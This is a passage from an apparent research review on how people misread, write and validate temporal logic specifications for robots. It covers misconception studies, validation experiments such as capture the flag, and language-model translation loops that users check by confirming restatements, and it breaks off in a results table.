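If nobody calls, the robot waits all night and the trace is {dock} forever. An engineer with this misconception believes that the formula allows this trace, but the trace violates it. On a trace question that tested this, about half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 answered incorrectly, as did two researchers. The faulty reference formula from the aerospace tests contains the same mistake. Even a correct answer can hide the misconception, as when people write (φ U ψ) ∧ F ψ, although "until" already implies F ψ. In the robot example, a realizability test would help the engineer, because the robot cannot make anyone call and so cannot guarantee that the formula holds.

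"Until" can also suggest that the earlier activity stops. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk on these misconceptions, contrast two instructions. A robot that won't leave the dock until its battery is full may stay there afterwards. But if its motor is on until it reaches the destination, most listeners would expect the motor to stop on arrival. The formula

motor U destination

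doesn't require that. It allows {motor}, {motor}, {motor, destination}, with the last state repeating, in which the motor never stops. To express the wish, the engineer would have to write motor U (¬motor ∧ destination). In the study by Greenman and colleagues, this misconception appeared when people judged traces or put formulas into English, but the researchers did not identify it in any formula that people wrote.

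The last of the four concerns "eventually", which many people take to refer to the first time something happens. One question asked for a formula that says the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A typical wrong answer was

F(red ∧ X G ¬red).

The formula F(red ∧ X G ¬red) requires only that the light be on in some state and off in every later one. The trace {red}, { }, {red}, { }, with the last state repeating, satisfies it because of the second red state, even though the light is on twice. The writer presumably assumed that F ("eventually") refers to the first red state. A correct formula is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also keeps the light off before that state. F(kitchen ∧ F office), the formula for visiting two rooms in order, has a similar problem. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption about "eventually" in answers from four researchers, in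 a published robotics paper and in several talks.

### Symbols, words and familiar meanings

Replacing the symbols with English words doesn't necessarily help. The students in 2021 used Electrum, a modelling language in which X was then written as "after". In English, "after" joins two clauses, so some students wrote "Red after (not Red)" to mean that red comes on and then goes off. Electrum treated the space before "after" as "and". One student's answer was supposed to describe a light that goes off and then on again. Because of the rule about spaces, it required the light to be on and off at once, which no trace satisfies. The maintainers of Alloy, the tool that Electrum extends, agreed to change the rule. The next group of students used "next_state" instead and seemed to do better.

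A satisfiability test would have caught that answer, but it would miss another common one, (G red) U ¬red. Any trace that starts with the light off satisfies this formula, because the second part of "until" is then already true and the first part doesn't matter. The formula is equivalent to ¬red, although Greenman and colleagues describe it as unsatisfiable. A vacuity check that handles "until" would reveal that G red has no effect.

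Earlier work suggests that people have similar problems outside temporal logic, with Z, a notation for specifying software with sets and logic. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, tested whether people reasoning about Z make the same systematic errors they make with logical words in ordinary language. The results suggest that their reasoning depends partly on how a specification is phrased, including how much it refers to a familiar subject and whether it uses negative terms. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, studied people reading and writing Z, and argue that difficulty in understanding specifications is one of the main obstacles to working with them.

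People can also misread a formula because it resembles a familiar pattern. G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)) says that whenever the light is on, it goes off in the next state and on again in the one after. Eight answers described this as a light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suggest that these readers might have avoided the error if they also had to write one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Judging everything that a specification allows is even harder.

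### Experts and finite traces

Greenman and colleagues extended the work to LTLf in their 2024 study of finite and infinite traces. It has over 3,000 answers in five sets, including one from a symposium on finite-trace logics in AI. The shares of wrong answers on the three tasks from the earlier study were:

| | Judging a trace | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students of LTLf planning, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
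| 18 students of LTLf planning, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium attendees and colleagues | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, after reading a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students of the same course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Even people with deep experience of temporal logic got a third of their formulas wrong. The table doesn't show that they understand LTLf less well than students do, because the groups answered different sets of questions. Each symposium participant received a random selection, and most were short of time because the organisers had set aside only 15 minutes.

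The figure for experts may also count some errors twice, because the writing questions asked for both an LTL and an LTLf version. The wrong formula for "red is on exactly once" appeared 24 times across the study, but only 14 people wrote it.

Knowing LTL can itself cause errors with finite traces. One question asked for a blue light that is on in the first state, off in the second, and alternates after that. Nine answers used weak next, the operator that is true at the last state, to give

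blue ∧ G(blue → X<sub>w</sub>(¬blue ∧ X<sub>w</sub> blue)).

With ordinary next in place of weak next, this is correct for infinite traces. As an LTLf formula, it also accepts the trace {blue}, which ends before the light has gone off. Conversely, six people wrote F G *green* as an LTL formula for "green is on in the final state". That formula is correct in LTLf, but LTL traces are infinite and have no final state.

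### Why judging one trace looks easiest

In all eight rows of the two tables, people made the fewest errors when judging traces and the most when writing formulas. This consistency is good evidence that people write formulas less reliably than they read them.

The advantage of judging a trace is probably smaller than it appears. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so someone who guesses will be right about half the time. If all the errors came from guessing, an error rate of 8% would mean that people didn't know the answer to about 17% of the questions, which is close to the symposium group's 20% error rate for describing formulas. Doubling the embedded-systems students' error rates gives 54% before the lecture and 40% after it, slightly above their rates for describing formulas. This correction is crude because people with a misconception choose the wrong answer with some confidence instead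 of guessing. Even with the doubled rates, every group made more errors in writing formulas than in judging traces.

Difficulty also depends on the trace. A reader may judge nine ordinary traces correctly but misjudge a tenth in which the condition after "until" never becomes true.

These tasks required people to compare a trace with a formula. Judging whether a trace fits a task described in words requires no knowledge of logic. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues present PICK, a tool that chooses among candidate formulas by asking users about traces that distinguish them. Users can also answer "unsure". In their experiment, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL did as well as participants trained in it. The candidates were formulas that people had written in the misconception studies, so they included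 realistic errors.

PICK's users needed more answers than perfect users would have. If each question halves the candidates, four answers are enough to choose among nine formulas, but according to the figures in *Eventually, Understanding*, the median user classified 13 traces. One reason is that PICK drops a candidate only after two answers count against it. In early trials with regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, a single contrary answer eliminated a candidate, and many participants eliminated them all. Requiring two answers made this much less common. Real users therefore make the kind of mistake that Roy and Huang's simulated user never made, but software can tolerate some of these mistakes if it asks more questions.

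### Whether training removes the errors

Some misconceptions seem to disappear quickly. Several students in 2020 thought X *red* implies that red is off now, but nobody made that error in the three later rounds. The 2024 study found that some beginners read X X X *red* as "red for the next three states". Greenman and colleagues had found no evidence of this misreading in their earlier study, and suggest it may be easy to correct.

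People with years of experience still make other errors, including the missing "always" and the assumption about "eventually". Lectures alone don't seem to explain the differences between groups. Three classes took almost the same LTL test. Students in a 2023 class on LTLf planning answered 92% correctly after one lecture on LTL. Logic students in 2021, who had four lectures and exercises, got roughly three quarters right, and embedded-systems students got 64%. The planning students were final-year undergraduates or master's students who had chosen a specialised subject, so their background probably mattered more than the lecture.

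The LTL Tutor is an attempt to teach the logic more systematically. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe how it works:

1. The program generates a formula, with a bias towards operators that the learner has recently misunderstood.
2. It alters the formula according to rules based on known misconceptions. For example, it changes G(engine → F headlight) to engine → F headlight, which lacks the "always".
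3. The learner sees an English description and chooses the matching formula, or sees a formula and decides which trace satisfies it.
4. After a wrong answer, the tutor gives the learner feedback on that question, such as an example that shows why the answer is wrong.
5. Once the learner has made five errors, the tutor also describes the most likely misconception and explains why it is wrong.

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23.4% of them incorrectly. A missing or added "always" was again the most common error, at 28.7% of the total. These rates can't be compared directly with those for writing formulas, because choosing a formula from a list is easier than writing one from scratch. The tutor's English may also have caused some errors. It describes F(n → G z) as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which Prasad and colleagues themselves call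 confusing.

The figures provide little evidence about learning. Users gave 530 wrong answers in total, so at most 106 of the 254 can have made the five errors needed to receive an explanation of a misconception. The tutor may also fail to detect one of the main problems, the belief that ψ need not happen in φ U ψ. Its rules represent this belief by changing φ U ψ to (φ U ψ) ∧ F ψ, but the two formulas are equivalent, so the altered version can't serve as a wrong answer.

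In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad and colleagues examine improvement by relating the chance of a correct answer to the student, the difficulty of the formula and the number of questions the student has already answered. This analysis can show whether people get better at the tutor's own questions. They report no test of learners before and after using the tutor. Researchers would need a separate test and a comparison group to find out whether people also write better formulas for a robot months later.

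Results from related subjects suggest that training could help. *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions* (Lu and Krishnamurthi, 2024) reports that a similar tutor for programming languages appears to improve understanding. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026) describes an experiment with 155 undergraduates using a tutor for logic problems. Students who had to correct faulty examples or fill in missing rules did significantly better on the final test than a comparison group. Similar exercises could suit temporal logic, with students correcting a faulty formula after seeing a trace that exposes the fault. But neither result shows that training removes errors in LTL, and the experts' performance suggests that it doesn't remove all of them.

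### A test with working robotics teams

All of these studies tested people on simple formulas outside a real project. A robotics engineer can run a simulation, use an analysis program or ask a colleague. Tools should catch some errors, particularly formulas that no trace satisfies, and Greenman and colleagues accept that access to semantic checks might have led to fewer mistakes.

Tools will not catch every misconception, however. Greenman and colleagues point out that if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way, a program that compares them will find no counterexample. A planner derives the robot's behaviour from the formula, so the two match by design. The missing "always" in the cleaning rule would show up in a simulation only if a cleaner appeared after the start and the planner still chose the corridor.

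Greenman and colleagues leave studies in realistic settings, with interacting components and verification tools, to future work. A useful study would give tasks to robotics teams that already work with temporal logic. Beforehand, someone outside the teams would define the intent of each task as a list of acceptable and unacceptable runs, including runs that expose each known misconception. The teams would not see this list. They would do some tasks with their usual tools and others without them, in random order. For each task, the researchers would test two formulas against the list: the team's first one and the one it was prepared to put on a robot.

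Suppose that 28% of formulas were wrong without tools, as for the researchers in 2021, and 10% were wrong with them. The study would need only about 70 formulas in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, if the formulas were independent. Formulas by the same team are likely to share errors, so the study would need more formulas than that, and enough teams to distinguish errors caused by the logic from errors caused by one laboratory's habits.

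## Whether people can judge everything a specification allows

In the studies of LTL and LTLf, people compared a formula with one trace or one sentence. Someone who approves a specification for a robot has a harder task, because the planner may return any trace the formula allows, and all of them have to be acceptable. Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can do this. Participants gave the right answer less than half the time in the first experiment and about two thirds of the time in the second, but the second gave them fewer answers to choose from.

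### One overlooked plan

Suppose a robot plays capture the flag on a grid. It starts at home, picks up the flag by reaching it, and wins if it brings the flag home without going near an opponent. Someone proposes the STL specification

F<sub>[0,20]</sub> flag ∧ F<sub>[0,30]</sub> home ∧ G<sub>[0,30]</sub> clear,

where *flag* and *home* are true when the robot is on those squares and *clear* is true when no opponent is near. The obvious plan reaches the flag by step 20, gets home by step 30 and wins. But the robot could also go to the flag and stay there. It was at home at step 0, so this plan satisfies the second clause too, and it loses. The specification should have been

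F<sub>[0,20]</sub>(flag ∧ F<sub>[0,10]</sub> home) ∧ G<sub>[0,30]</sub> clear.

A reader can understand every symbol of the faulty version and still approve it. Trying a few plans may not reveal the fault. If the formula allows twenty kinds of route and one of them loses, trying five of them at random gives a one-in-four chance of finding it. Otherwise all five win, as they would with a correct formula, and the reader has no reason to be less confident.

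If the robot can move in four directions or stay put, there are 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, sequences of 30 moves, so nobody can try every plan. A person has to reason about groups of plans at once or look for one that loses.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

In 2023, Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults this kind of problem. They recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and also emailed formal-methods research groups other than their own. Participants learned the game and the STL notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then saw 30 cases, which software picked at random from a set of 60. A case was a map with a specification for the blue team, and any opponents on the map stood still. There were three possible answers:

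- The specification is valid, because some plan satisfies it and every such plan wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

The last answer is right for the faulty formula above. If the flag were 25 steps away, "no plan" would be right, because the robot could not reach it by step 20.

Participants saw the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, English text with each proposition on its own line and the nested parts indented, and a decision tree. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents for each right answer, with a $25 bonus for the best performance.

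The 62 people scored an average of 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The margin of error for a group this size puts the true average between about 40% and 50%. That is better than the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers, but no better than the roughly 50% someone would score by always answering "valid", since half of the 60 specifications were valid.

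Individual scores varied considerably, and much of the variation came from real differences between people, since luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 9 percentage points on 30 questions. When Siu and colleagues analysed all the factors together, familiarity with formal methods and level of education both predicted accuracy. Taken alone, familiarity correlated modestly with the score (0.28), and the correlation for education was not significant.

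The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text and several said it helped to see what the symbols meant. Unfamiliar notation is therefore unlikely to be the main difficulty, and making the symbols friendlier would probably not be enough to let people check specifications.

The complexity of the formula had no significant effect either, though there was a slight trend towards more errors on complex ones. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the specifications were no longer than a paragraph of text, and much shorter than anything in a real system.

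### A bias towards accepting

Most errors were about specifications that allowed a loss, which people judged wrongly more often than correctly. They judged valid specifications correctly more often than wrongly. Both effects were large.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. In the flag example, this gives the wrong answer. They also cite psychological research showing that people process negative information more slowly and tend to avoid the effort. But stopping early cannot be the whole explanation. Someone who found a winning plan for every valid specification, and recognised every specification that no plan satisfies, would have scored over 50% even if they missed every losing plan. The participants must have made many mistakes on these easier cases as well.

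In a safety check, approving a bad formula is worse than rejecting a good one, because the bad formula ends up on a robot, while the rejection takes up some of an engineer's time. The bias toward approval can also make overall accuracy misleading. If nine out of ten specifications that reach a hospital are right, a reviewer who approves everything is 90% accurate but catches no faults. The hospital needs to know what share of the faulty specifications the reviewer would catch.

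Siu and colleagues looked for the same bias in the trace-judging answers from *Little Tricky Logic*, separating the traces that satisfied the formula from those that violated it. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except violating traces in the group of 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The 57 students of 2021 also seemed to find violating traces harder. This is weak support for the bias, since a test on 11 people can easily miss a real difference, and even in that group, wrong answers did not significantly outnumber right ones. The results do fit the idea that judging a single trace is much easier than judging all of them.

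People also had little sense of when they were wrong. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment rated their confidence after each answer, and the ratings were slightly higher for right answers, but the difference was too small to be useful (an effect size of 0.09, where 0.2 already counts as small). The thirteen participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A manager who asked such people how sure they were would learn almost nothing about which approvals to recheck.

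Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found something similar in ordinary software. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions (checks on a function's output) written by language models. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

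Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as incorrect if it rejects at least one right output, so the faulty assertions were too strict, whereas the faulty specifications in the game allowed too much. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it should return [1], but the incorrect assertion requires the repeated 1 and so rejects that answer. The tendency to accept faulty specifications therefore extends to those that are too strict.

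The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described its function. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a separate measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect, so they were not much better at noticing when an assertion allowed too much. When ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud, they often compared the assertion's clauses directly with the documentation. That method can easily miss a fault like the repeated 1, because the assertion refers to the right lists and the right order. The study did not involve robots or temporal logic, so it is a parallel rather than a replication.

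### Drawing example runs

Hurley and colleagues then tested whether people would do better if they had to "show their work" by drawing example runs. The idea comes from research on education, where active learning means that students do something with the material instead of only reading or listening. (The method of Roy and Huang has the same name but is unrelated, since the learner there is a program.)

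There were 55 participants, again mostly from the general public. In this game, the robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols, and the only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid". Four people thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers left them out of the statistics. The other 51 belonged to one of three groups:

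- The control group simply answered.
- The drawing group had to draw paths first. Before answering "valid", they had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost.
- The feedback group did the same, but software rejected any path that broke the specification. After three failed attempts in a row, a participant could give up and guess, and the guess counted as wrong.

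| | Control | Drawing | Drawing with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| Excluded because they gave up on the task | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | 62% ± 13% | 66% ± 16% | 67% ± 16% |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |

All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. Hurley and colleagues consider an accuracy of 60 to 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

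People often drew paths that broke the specification while believing they were exploring what it allowed. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke it, although the instructions asked for paths that satisfied it and such paths always existed. Some missed a time limit by one step, others left whole parts of the formula unmet, and a few were too short to mean anything. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 paths, or 21%.

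Even a correct drawing did not reliably lead to a correct answer. When the specification was valid, right answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with paths that satisfied it, but when it was invalid, wrong answers were more likely to. The rules of the task probably explain why. With the faulty flag formula, someone could draw three correct winning paths and wrongly answer "valid", or draw a losing path that the formula forbids and answer "invalid", which would be right by accident. So some people in the drawing group probably gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

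Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing led people to focus on a small part of what the formula allowed. One participant avoided this by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it could not get caught, the participant checked whether it might fail to reach the goal in time. The task requires this kind of search for counterexamples, but most people did not describe doing one.

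The bias towards accepting did not show up this time, as accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid. This may be because participants in two of the groups had to draw three paths to answer "valid" but only one to answer "invalid", which made approval more work. The experiment was also much smaller, with about 430 answers after exclusions compared with 1,860 in the first, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

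Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. According to the appendix to Hurley and colleagues' paper, it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group, although the group that drew without feedback came closest to a significant difference. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this link was stronger on the questions they got wrong.

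### What the two percentages can show

Overall accuracy was 20 points higher in the second experiment, at 65%, but the two scores are not directly comparable because guessing would score 33% with the first experiment's three answers and 50% with the second's two. The first group covered about 18% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, and the second about 30%. The first experiment also marked people wrong if they noticed that a specification was invalid but gave the wrong reason, while the second didn't ask for a reason. The games, instructions and formulas differed as well, and Hurley and colleagues excluded the eight people who gave up.

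The lack of a significant difference between the three groups also doesn't show that drawing is useless. After the exclusions, the control group had 13 people and each drawing group had 15. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between the control group and the feedback group is

15 × √(1/13 + 1/15) ≈ 5.7 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual 5% significance level, the true benefit would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 16 points. Hurley and colleagues would more likely than not have missed a benefit of 10 points. Combining the two drawing groups lowers the detectable benefit to about 14 points, which is still large. The 5-point difference they measured is compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 17. To detect a true gain of 5 points reliably, they would have needed about 140 people in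 each group.

The scoring may have understated any benefit of feedback in two ways. The guesses that counted as wrong made up 8 of the feedback group's 160 answers, so if half of them were right, the group's score should be two or three points higher. The scores also exclude people who gave up, and more people gave up in the control group. If those people had scored 50%, including them would lower the control group to 59% and the feedback group to 66%, a gap of 7 points instead of 5.

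The small number of questions also limited the study. With ten questions and an accuracy of 65%, luck alone produces a standard deviation of 15 points, the same as the one observed. The scores therefore hardly separated good validators from poor ones, which may be why Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of education or familiarity with formal methods.

Even so, the results make a dramatic improvement unlikely. A gain of 17 points over the control group would still bring accuracy to only 79%.

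### Novices, games and borrowed intentions

Most of the participants were novices, whom Siu and colleagues included to reflect the likely users of robots, so there is little evidence about experts. Because there were only 13 experts and their scores varied widely, their average is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. In the second experiment, only seven people rated their familiarity above the middle of the scale.

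Practice may matter more than training. According to Siu and colleagues' summary of Vinter's research on the notation Z, short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy. Reviewers who had practised this particular task for years might do much better, although nobody seems to have tested any.

It is fair to object that the training lasted only one session, especially in the second experiment. Hurley and colleagues cite an analysis of 225 studies in which active learning improved results in science and engineering courses, but they note that much of the strong evidence comes from teaching that lasted a semester or more. Studies of single sessions have had mixed results. They accept that their experiment can't rule out a benefit from longer training.

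It is less clear whether the artificial setting makes people look better or worse at judging specifications. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people struggle with a goal as simple as winning a game, they will probably do worse with "complete the task safely". But a nurse who has walked the same corridor for years might spot a dangerous route through it, where someone new to a grid game would miss one. Hurley and colleagues agree that people who know the task would be better participants. Familiarity could also hurt people's judgment, since Vinter found that they fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things. Siu and colleagues do not claim that their percentages apply to real validation.

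The software in the feedback group only checked paths that people had already drawn, and no participant could ask a program to search for a losing plan. In practice, an engineer could ask a program whether the flag formula allows the robot to reach the flag and never return. The program would find that losing plan immediately, but only if the engineer thought to ask.

Both experiments also gave participants a goal, winning the game, instead of asking for their own. Winning has an exact definition, so a program could have answered every question, and Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that one could treat the task as verification. They needed an exact definition to mark the answers, and a real user's wishes don't come with one. Participants may have been worse at applying somebody else's goal than their own. But the game also spared them from having to decide what they wanted in cases like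 that of the robot caught in the corridor when cleaning starts. On balance, real validation is probably harder than the game, at least for people with the same training.

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) came closer to using people's own understanding of a goal. Participants looked at examples of coloured objects packed in a box, then gave eight demonstrations of the patterns they had noticed. Software inferred a specification from the demonstrations. Participants then responded to new arrangements, some following the inferred specification and others following an explicit one. They judged the results against patterns they had recognised for themselves, although the researchers had chosen the examples.

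### Choices and edge cases

No direct replication of either experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. Researchers have developed some of the remedies the two papers suggest, but have mostly not tested them on people.

Siu and colleagues proposed showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid. A person can't say yes to all of them, so the bias towards accepting should matter less. The closest existing test is the PICK experiment, in which untrained people did as well as trained ones, but they judged single traces and never a whole formula. The list may also contain no valid specification. If every specification on it lets the robot arrive with an empty tray, the user will pick one anyway unless "none of these" is a real option, and to choose that option the user still has to notice what is missing.

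Roy and Huang ask users only about traces because they do not expect non-experts to be able to judge a whole formula. Some earlier learning programs, including one by Camacho and McIlraith, use "equivalence queries", which require the user to judge one. Answering such a query is at least as demanding as the drawing groups' task, because the user must also notice if the formula is too strict.

Hurley and colleagues suggested that software could look for edge cases, runs that satisfy the specification but violate the intent. They proposed generating a varied set of runs with very low robustness, meaning runs that only just satisfy the formula. The flag example shows a difficulty with this. Let *flag* and *home* mean that the distance to that square is less than 1, and let *clear* mean that the distance to the nearest opponent is more than 1. Suppose the robot goes to the flag, stays there and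 never comes closer than 3 to an opponent. The three clauses then have these values:

- *flag*: 1 − 0 = 1, when the robot reaches the flag
- *home*: 1 − 0 = 1, at step 0
- *clear*: 3 − 1 = 2, at the closest approach

The robustness is the smallest of these, which is 1. No run can score higher because the *flag* clause can't exceed 1, so the losing run satisfies the formula as well as any run can. A search for low robustness would return runs that pass close to an opponent, and the user would rightly accept any that also bring the flag home. The losing run, which stays at the flag, might be included only because the set must be varied. Comparing the formula with the corrected version would find this run directly, since it satisfies only the original, but somebody would have to propose the corrected version first.

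Recent tools use parts of this idea. *SPECOLA* (2026) computes the robustness of simulated robot runs and helps researchers decide which to watch. In its case studies, watching a few of these selected runs gave further insight into the robot's behaviour. But the runs all come from one robot controller, so researchers will not see a bad run that the formula allows if this controller never produces it. STL Debugger does not have this limitation because it generates example signals from the formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which turns dangerous traffic situations into STL, reports that STL Debugger helped even the paper's authors, who have a background in logic. Neither paper compares its results with those of people who worked without the tool.

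Showing people runs that the formula forbids may also help. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles*, studied people using a model finder, a program that produces examples satisfying a formal description. Examples that did not satisfy the description were useful in certain settings, but the benefit of showing several examples at once was less clear. With a robot, a forbidden run that the user would have accepted would also show that the formula is too strict. Neither of the two validation experiments tested for this, except when no plan satisfied the formula.

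### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would need to separate the effect of reading a formula from the effect of seeing well-chosen runs. The participants should be people who might approve a robot's task in practice, such as engineers and ward staff, and they should practise over several sessions. The researchers could first ask each person to judge many animated delivery runs, without any formulas, so that the intention being tested is the participant's own. Some weeks later, the same person would receive specifications that either agree with those judgements or contain one planted fault. Some faults would make the specification too permissive and others too strict, and a few would involve things that no proposition in the formula represents, such as the sample in the tray.

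Each person would work under three conditions, in random order and with the same time limit. In the first, they would see only the specification, in their preferred format. In the second, they would see only runs that software selected as edge cases, including some that the specification forbids. In the third, they would see both. The researchers would record both the share of faulty specifications that people reject and the share of good ones that they accept, so that someone who approved everything would not appear skilled.

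If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the first experiment, and people's scores under two conditions correlate at 0.5, about 30 people would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. Using separate groups for each condition would require about 63 people per group.

If trained people caught nearly all the faults from the specification alone, the case for reading formulas would be much stronger. If they did as well with the runs alone as with both the runs and the specification, the formula would add nothing to the check, and users could leave it to the planner. If they missed the empty tray under every condition because neither the formula nor the selected runs showed what was in it, neither better reading nor better examples would solve the problem.

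## Whether confirmation in ordinary language catches a wrong formula

Participants in the capture-the-flag experiments had to work out what a specification would allow. It seems easier for a user to read "the robot will do this" and say whether that was the request. In a preprint of September 2026, Ye and Yin built a system around this kind of confirmation and reported that it corrected nearly all the formulas from strong language models. But a language model played the user in the main runs, and when real people took part, nobody checked whether the formulas they approved were right.

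### From the formula back to a sentence

The system works as follows:

1. A language model translates the user's request into an STL formula.
2. The system restates the formula in ordinary language.
3. The user compares the restatement with what they want, and either accepts it or describes the mistake in ordinary language.
4. After a correction, the model writes a new formula and the system returns to step 2. It gives up after ten rounds.

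In one example, the request is "The projector blackout blind must remain closed for the next 5 minutes." A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, translates this as F<sub>[0,300]</sub> *blind_closed*, and the restatement reads "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user, who has never heard of F or G, replies that the blind must stay closed throughout, not just for an instant. The model then changes the formula to G<sub>[0,300]</sub> *blind_closed*, and the user accepts the new restatement.

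This works only if the restatement describes the formula and not the request. A program that could see both might hide the error by writing "the blind stays closed for five minutes", which the user would approve. Ye and Yin therefore give the back-translator only the formula and instruct it not to infer or repair anything. Newcomb and Ochoa, who also want non-experts to be able to check formulas, have the translating model explain its own work by linking phrases of the requirement to parts of the formula. This is riskier because the explanation may reflect the requirement rather than the formula actually written. Their accuracy figures come from manual evaluation of the formulas, so they don't show whether a non-expert could find a mistake from the explanation.

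Ye and Yin compare their loop to an amplifier with feedback. If the amplifier multiplies a signal by *A* and feeds back a fraction β of its output, the overall gain is *A*/(1 + *A*β). With β = 0.1, halving *A* from 1,000 to 500 only lowers the gain from 9.9 to 9.8. Similarly, a poor translator can end up with good formulas if the restatements are accurate. But raising β by a tenth lowers the gain by about 9%, and the loop similarly has a hard time correcting errors in the restatements. In one session, a simulated user asked to charge a battery whenever solar generation was greater than household demand. The first formula was right, but the back-translator rendered ">" as "not equal to". The user objected, the translator repeated its correct formula, and this went on for ten rounds until the session failed.

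### Correcting fragments, or asking first

An earlier tool, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), lets users correct a translation piece by piece. A language model lists phrases from the request beside the formula fragments it produced for them. The user can add, delete or edit these pairs, and the model then translates the request again.

One test sentence was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The tool produced G(*a* → X X *b*), which requires *b* exactly two steps later. The person who wrote the sentence meant G(*a* → (*b* ∨ X *b*)), which requires *b* at the same step as *a* or one step later. Editing the fragment for the second half of the sentence fixed the formula. Many readers would probably have taken the sentence to mean that *b* must hold in both of the next two steps, so only the writer could say which meaning was intended.

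Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult. The first translation was right for 16 of them (44.4%), and 31 (86.1%) were right after at most three rounds of editing. Cosler and colleagues seem to have made the corrections themselves, and they had the experts' formulas to work from. The results show that editing fragments can repair a translation when the editor knows what is wrong, but not that a user would find the error. To fix it, the user would also have to understand notation such as *b* ∨ X *b*.

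*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks the user questions before translating a request into a formula. One model looks for missing times, numbers or conditions, and another looks for wording with several meanings. To decide what to ask about an ambiguous request, the system generates several formulas, translates them back into English and looks for differences. The user sees only the resulting question.

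In their main example, if signal *x*₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal *x*₂ should decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks how far *x*₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

F<sub>[10,150]</sub>(*x*₁ > 0.2) → G<sub>[0,30]</sub>(*x*₂ < 0.5).

The formula matches neither answer. If *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the user wants *x*₂ to fall by 0.5 between 100 and 130 seconds. The formula instead requires *x*₂ to be below 0.5 from 0 to 30 seconds. Ye and Yin object that clarification cannot detect a mistranslation of a clear request, and this formula is a good example. A restatement that mentioned "the first 30 seconds" would at least have given the user a chance to reject it.

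People often overlook ambiguity, and questions do help with that. Fang and colleagues taught three computer science students the basics of STL and asked them to identify defective requirements. The students' answers were correct about 72–73% of the time for ambiguity and 79–82% for missing information. The software scored around 90% or better on both, though it had been trained on thousands of similar examples. A user who overlooks an ambiguous phrase in the request may also overlook it in the restatement.

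When people answered its questions, ClarifySTL produced correct formulas for 91.5–98.4% of defective requirements, depending on defect type and dataset. All ten people had at least three years' experience with STL, and they answered questions about requirements they had been given, not their own. When two of them clarified the same requirement, their answers led to different formulas about one time in eight.

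### Five hundred requirements and a simulated user

Ye and Yin tested their loop on 500 requirements that experts had written for driver-assistance systems, automated guided vehicles, drones and smart homes. Of these, 335 were ordinary, well-specified requirements, 122 came from cases that the experts had annotated with a mistranslation, and 43 left out something necessary, such as a threshold or a time limit. They also ran a smaller test with people, which used 40 requirements for each model:

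| Translating model | First formula correct | Accepted by the automated judge within ten rounds | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 3 of 40 |
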